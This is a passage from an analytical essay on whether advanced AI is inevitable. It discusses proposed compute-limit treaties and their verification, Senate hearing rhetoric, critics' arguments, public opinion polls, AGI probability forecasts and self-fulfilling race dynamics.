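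Scher and colleagues, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed much stricter limits in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited any training run above 10^24 operations and monitored those between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing AI systems could keep running. The coalition would also ban research that led toward superintelligence or made violations harder to detect. If algorithms kept improving at the sixfold rate, the training run for the same imagined research AI would fit under the 10^24 limit in about five years. It would take much longer if the research ban worked.

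The coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At typical training speeds, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. A thousand smuggled H100s could reach the upper limit in a month, so even a modest hidden stock would be dangerous.

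The limit of 10^24 is strict. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about four and five times as much training compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They also think that partial measures would fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused but did not enforce a pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

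### Verification, trust and lost benefits

Each government would have to verify that the other wasn't secretly training a forbidden model. Both have military data centers they don't want the other to see. A secret research program would be harder to find than a large data center, because it might consist of a few dozen people and some ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which would help only if some of the people involved were willing to talk.

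Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep mistrust. This is good evidence that enemies can agree to inspections, but trained models are harder to inspect than missiles, which inspectors could count. A model is a file of about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that its owner has deleted every copy. An agreement therefore works much better before someone trains a dangerous model than afterwards.

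The Soviet biological weapons program is a reason to insist on strict inspection, although Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that what inspectors learn could make a later race more reckless. The proposal also allows the coalition to disrupt AI development in countries that refuse to comply, if sanctions fail. Attacking a nuclear power's data centers could start a war, which would be more certain to kill people than the AI.

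Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. For Amodei, the main loss would be medical progress. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Whether halting AI development would save lives overall depends heavily on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. Chronic illnesses such as cancer and heart disease kill more than 40 million people a year, so a ten-year halt that delayed cures for all of them by ten years would lead to about 400 million deaths. A 10 percent chance of human extinction, a figure that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept, amounts to about 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. At that level of risk, the halt would prevent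 more deaths than it caused if it removed all of the risk, but only about as many as it caused if it removed half. At a risk of 1 percent, it would cause far more deaths than it prevented.

This calculation overstates the harm of a halt in some ways, since existing AI would still help medical researchers and no AI is likely to cure every disease at once. It also leaves out future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Disagreements about the treaty are mostly about the size of the risk and whether researchers could use the time to reduce it. The proposal is hard to defend for anyone who thinks extinction is very unlikely or that another decade of research would not help.

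### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait, and judges whether each could be reversed. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, a new and more efficient kind of AI, and the creation, release or escape of a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips and society's growing dependence on AI, and only four readily reversible. Three of those four are political: the influence of AI companies, the refusal of states to accept inspections, and weak enforcement.

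Unlike a government's decision about inspections, the discovery of an algorithm can't be reversed. Nobody can tell in advance which chip sale or discovery will make control impossible, so Barnett recommends modest precautions now. Barnett wants governments to find out where the chips are, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, and require companies to report what their models can do. These steps would not affect AI progress until someone decided to slow it.

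Export controls show a conflict within this strategy. They make monitoring easier by keeping advanced chips, and the machines that make them, in fewer places. But they also give China a strong reason to build a separate supply chain. Chinese leaders may also see an agreement proposed by the government that imposed the controls as another attempt to hold them back, which is how Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan.

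Barnett also doesn't fully address a problem with his definition of a dangerous model, which includes any model that can substantially help build a catastrophically harmful successor. He assumes no existing model qualifies, so people could keep using today's AI during a halt. But METR thinks AI's help already explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that help counts as substantial, monitoring large training runs is already not enough, and governments would also have to monitor how people use finished models, which can run on a few chips.

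### The four versions of the inevitability claim

Nothing that happened between 2023 and 2026 is evidence against the claim that someone will eventually build advanced AI. The longest deliberate halt to training lasted only weeks. Even the 2025 statement and the proposed treaty would only postpone superintelligence until people could build it safely.

The record supports the prediction that advanced AI will arrive soon if policy stays roughly as it is. AI progress sped up in the same months that its leading developers asked for limits, and Congress passed none. A six-week delay is well within a forecast's margin of several years. A treaty banning large training runs would be a reason to change such a forecast, but neither government has proposed one.

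There is less support for the idea that AI must take one particular form. In 2026, officials and executives decided who could use the strongest models, when the public could have them, and whether outsiders could observe the companies' work. The Commerce Department changed who could use the models with a single order. If a model that only a company's staff can use comes to matter more than the products on sale, decisions like these will have caused it.

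The claim that no feasible policy could prevent advanced AI is still largely untested. The failed attempts were letters, a voluntary accord without penalties, and a bill that has not passed. None of these resembles a verified agreement between the United States and China. The two countries may well be unable to make such an agreement, and it gets harder each year as algorithms improve. Vinge predicted that AI would advance even if all governments were in deadly fear of it. In September 2026 the American president was still calling efforts to limit AI a conspiracy, so his government's failure to slow it is little evidence of what frightened governments could do.

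## Who believes AI is inevitable, and what the belief does

In 2023, people at US Senate hearings were already talking as if nobody could slow AI, though the government had not yet seriously tried. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI oversight, held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, many of them from technology companies. Leach grouped passages of about three lines by theme and found three assumptions that industry witnesses often made and senators shared: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

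William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." He reasoned that anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. That was true of the software, but the chips that train the most powerful systems, which his own company sells, have to be physically shipped. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the pause some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with very few police.

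Sam Altman described two options to the senators. OpenAI could release its systems gradually, which would give people time to adjust, or it could build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once. Because he left out the option of not building AI, Leach infers that he assumed it was inevitable, though he never told the senators so.

Leach's examples show that some influential people made the assumption, but she doesn't count how often they made it or anyone disputed it. Two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The examples also don't show that senators got the idea from industry. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back, before Dally used the same image at the third.

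Leach also argues that this belief kept Blumenthal from considering rules that would slow AI or limit the companies' power, but that goes too far. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed that an independent body license the companies that develop the most advanced models. Someone who thinks AI is inevitable can still want strict rules for it, and may want them more for that reason.

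She also complains that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by calling AI inevitable while warning that regulation could hold it back. They may have meant that AI was inevitable in the world but not in the United States, which would be consistent. Dally, for example, wanted to preserve the American lead. But that argument is about who gets AI first, and a senator could reasonably decide that safety mattered more.

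### Rival views of technological history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown University political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini trace disagreement about AI's future to rival views of the past. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with skeptics. The two groups differ on whether anything but a living brain can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall.

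People who expect progress to keep accelerating and people who expect it to level off have both made poor predictions. The historian Henry Adams, who began by extrapolating from coal production, predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil still expects exponential growth, because he thinks a steeper curve begins whenever one technology levels off. His critic Theodore Modis thinks the overall curve will flatten too. In 2005 Modis fitted a flattening curve to internet use and expected growth to stop at around 72 percent, but about 92 percent of Americans are now online.

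Probabilities from expert surveys can also rest on an assumption about history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used such surveys instead of Kurzweil's curves in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organized, whose attendees were probably more likely than other researchers to expect AGI.

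Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate is about questions without scientific answers. This is convincing for predictions about the next century, but less so for the next few years. One skeptical argument they describe is that AI trained on human examples would only copy what people do. This technical claim has failed, because an OpenAI model has since disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had not settled in 80 years.

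### Who gains from the claim

Several critics think people call AI inevitable because it is useful to say so. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, writes that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI. The reasoning is that if one company doesn't build it, another will. The institute thinks this helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes.

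The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar case in *The Guardian* and in his newsletter, Obsolete. He quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "Technology happens because it is possible", a deliberate echo of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Lovely replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices, and that people have influenced the forces behind those choices before. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) goes further and calls the warnings of Altman and Musk "politics masked as predictions". He argues that they let developers pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment and very little regulation.

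A company's motives are a good reason to check its claims, but the claims may still be true. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge had no AI company to promote when they concluded that competition would drive the technology forward. Some of the people who most want to stop AI also believe that a race is under way.

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for limits on their own industry, which is another difficulty for the account O'Sullivan published in December 2025. David Sacks called the request self-interested too, and he may be right. But if asking for regulation and opposing it both count as signs of self-interest, nothing the companies ask for could count against O'Sullivan's account.

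The AI Now Institute also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is some evidence against AGI arriving soon by that route, but little evidence that nobody will build it, because researchers keep changing their approaches and better algorithms have produced much of the progress since.

### What pollsters have asked

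Sixty-four percent of American adults said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, according to a survey of 2,140 adults that the polling center AP-NORC conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. Overall, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

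Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 65 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 percent in February. In the Pew poll, 19 percent chose "about the right pace" and 16 percent chose "not sure". According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September poll, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

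These questions measure what people want, not whether they think anyone could stop AI. A Fox News poll came a little closer to measuring that belief. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. But voters can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI without thinking that AI is unstoppable.

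RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* relies on an Ipsos poll about people's feelings and expectations to describe Americans as anxious about AI "even as they see its expansion as all but inevitable". Expecting AI to spread is different from believing that no policy could prevent it. Most people expect taxes to rise, for example, but know that a legislature could cut them.

Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 46 percent of 1,787 readers polled wanted to stop AI development now and 30 percent wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. Most of those who left comments thought AI development had already gone too far for a delay. People who choose to answer a website's poll don't represent the public, and nobody knows how the commenters voted. Still, people can easily want to stop something while expecting to fail.

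No published experiment seems to have tested whether believing that AI is inevitable makes people less willing to support rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study who supports slowing AI or banning some kinds of it. It examined trust and perceived risk as possible explanations, but not belief in inevitability.

In the nearest experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans short messages about AI's environmental effects (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. Researchers could use the same design to tell one group that nobody can stop AI and another that countries have held back powerful technologies before. People who expect AI to arrive might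 give up on rules or, like Blumenthal, demand them.

### Why a high probability is not inevitability

Forecasters' estimates sometimes include the chance that people will stop AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated that chance separately. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with a limit of $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions for reaching it by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had been met.

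| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Companies build enough chips and power plants | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
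| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

Multiplied together, the probabilities of the ten conditions come to 0.4 percent. Regulation and delay caused by AI, which would include a superintelligent system warning people to slow down, together have a 37 percent chance of derailing the technology. Even if the other eight conditions were certain to be met, transformative AGI would therefore have only a 63 percent chance of arriving by 2043.

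However, deliberate slowing hardly affects Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own total. Without it, the total rises only from 0.4 to 0.6 percent, because they thought the technology itself was so unlikely. Raising each of the first five of their ten probabilities to 90 percent would bring the total to 22 percent. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, but they defend each of theirs.

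Several of the technical estimates now look too pessimistic. One reason to doubt that AI could learn quickly was that people acquire many skills through years of feedback, one attempt after another. Companies have since trained models by having many copies practice at once, which works well for tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming. Companies also spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so money for chips has been easier to find than a skeptic might have expected in 2023.

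Their lowest estimate, for running costs, depends on how much calculation a brain does. They put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, though they allowed that AI might need ten thousand times less or more. If an Nvidia H100 costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, enough H100s to match the lower figure would cost $750,000 an hour. Davidson and Houlden's figure for a human lifetime of learning works out to about 10^15 operations per second over thirty years, which would cost about $8 an hour. Today's models already do a lot of skilled work for far less than $750,000 an hour, so Davidson and Houlden's figure seems a better guide to what AI needs.

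A total of 0.4 percent is therefore hard to defend now, but none of this evidence is about robots, which their definition requires. They also expected public anxiety and government action. Polls show plenty of anxiety, but Congress has passed no law to slow AI.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is far more optimistic about the technology. In November 2026 he provisionally gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. It could be expensive, rare and unable to do physical tasks, so it is a much easier target than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set.

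Even Legg gives a 35 percent chance that minimal AGI won't arrive by that date. A forecast of 99 percent wouldn't make it inevitable either. Someone can be 99 percent sure that a neighbor won't sell her house this year, though nothing prevents her from selling it. Forecasts include guesses about what people will choose to do, and people can still choose differently, however confident the guess is.

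### How the belief could make itself true

Each developer may go ahead because it expects the others to, even if all of them would rather stop. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

In an assurance game, believing that a race is inevitable can cause one. Suppose two governments will each hold back from building advanced AI if they see at least a one-in-three chance that the other will hold back too. Both put that chance at one-half until their advisers convince them that a race is inevitable, and both estimates fall to one-fifth. Both governments then build, and the advisers appear to have been right.

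The same advice would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would build anyway. So the belief can cause a race only if the race was otherwise avoidable.

With more developers, a small difference in attitudes can matter a great deal, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed with an example about riots. Suppose one of ten developers will build no matter what, the second will build if at least one other does, the third if at least two others do, and so on. Then all ten build. If the second developer instead waits for two others, only the first builds, although the other nine have not changed. One builder may be enough to produce advanced AI, but governments could restrain one company much more easily than ten.

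The evidence that this happens in practice is mostly what people say about their own motives. One example is Musk's reason for joining the race. Another is Lovely's report that people inside AI laboratories think someone less responsible will build AGI if they don't. These statements fit the theory, but people who wanted to build AI for money or glory would have good reason to say the same thing.

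The atomic bomb is better evidence, because the people involved acted on an expectation that turned out to be wrong. Joseph Rotblat and others feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. Rotblat left the project, which suggests that this fear really had been his motive, but almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. A project that starts from a mistaken belief about a rival can therefore continue after people no longer hold that belief.

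A prediction can also lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. President Kennedy warned that many countries might soon have nuclear weapons if nobody acted. That did not happen, partly because governments took the danger as a reason to negotiate.
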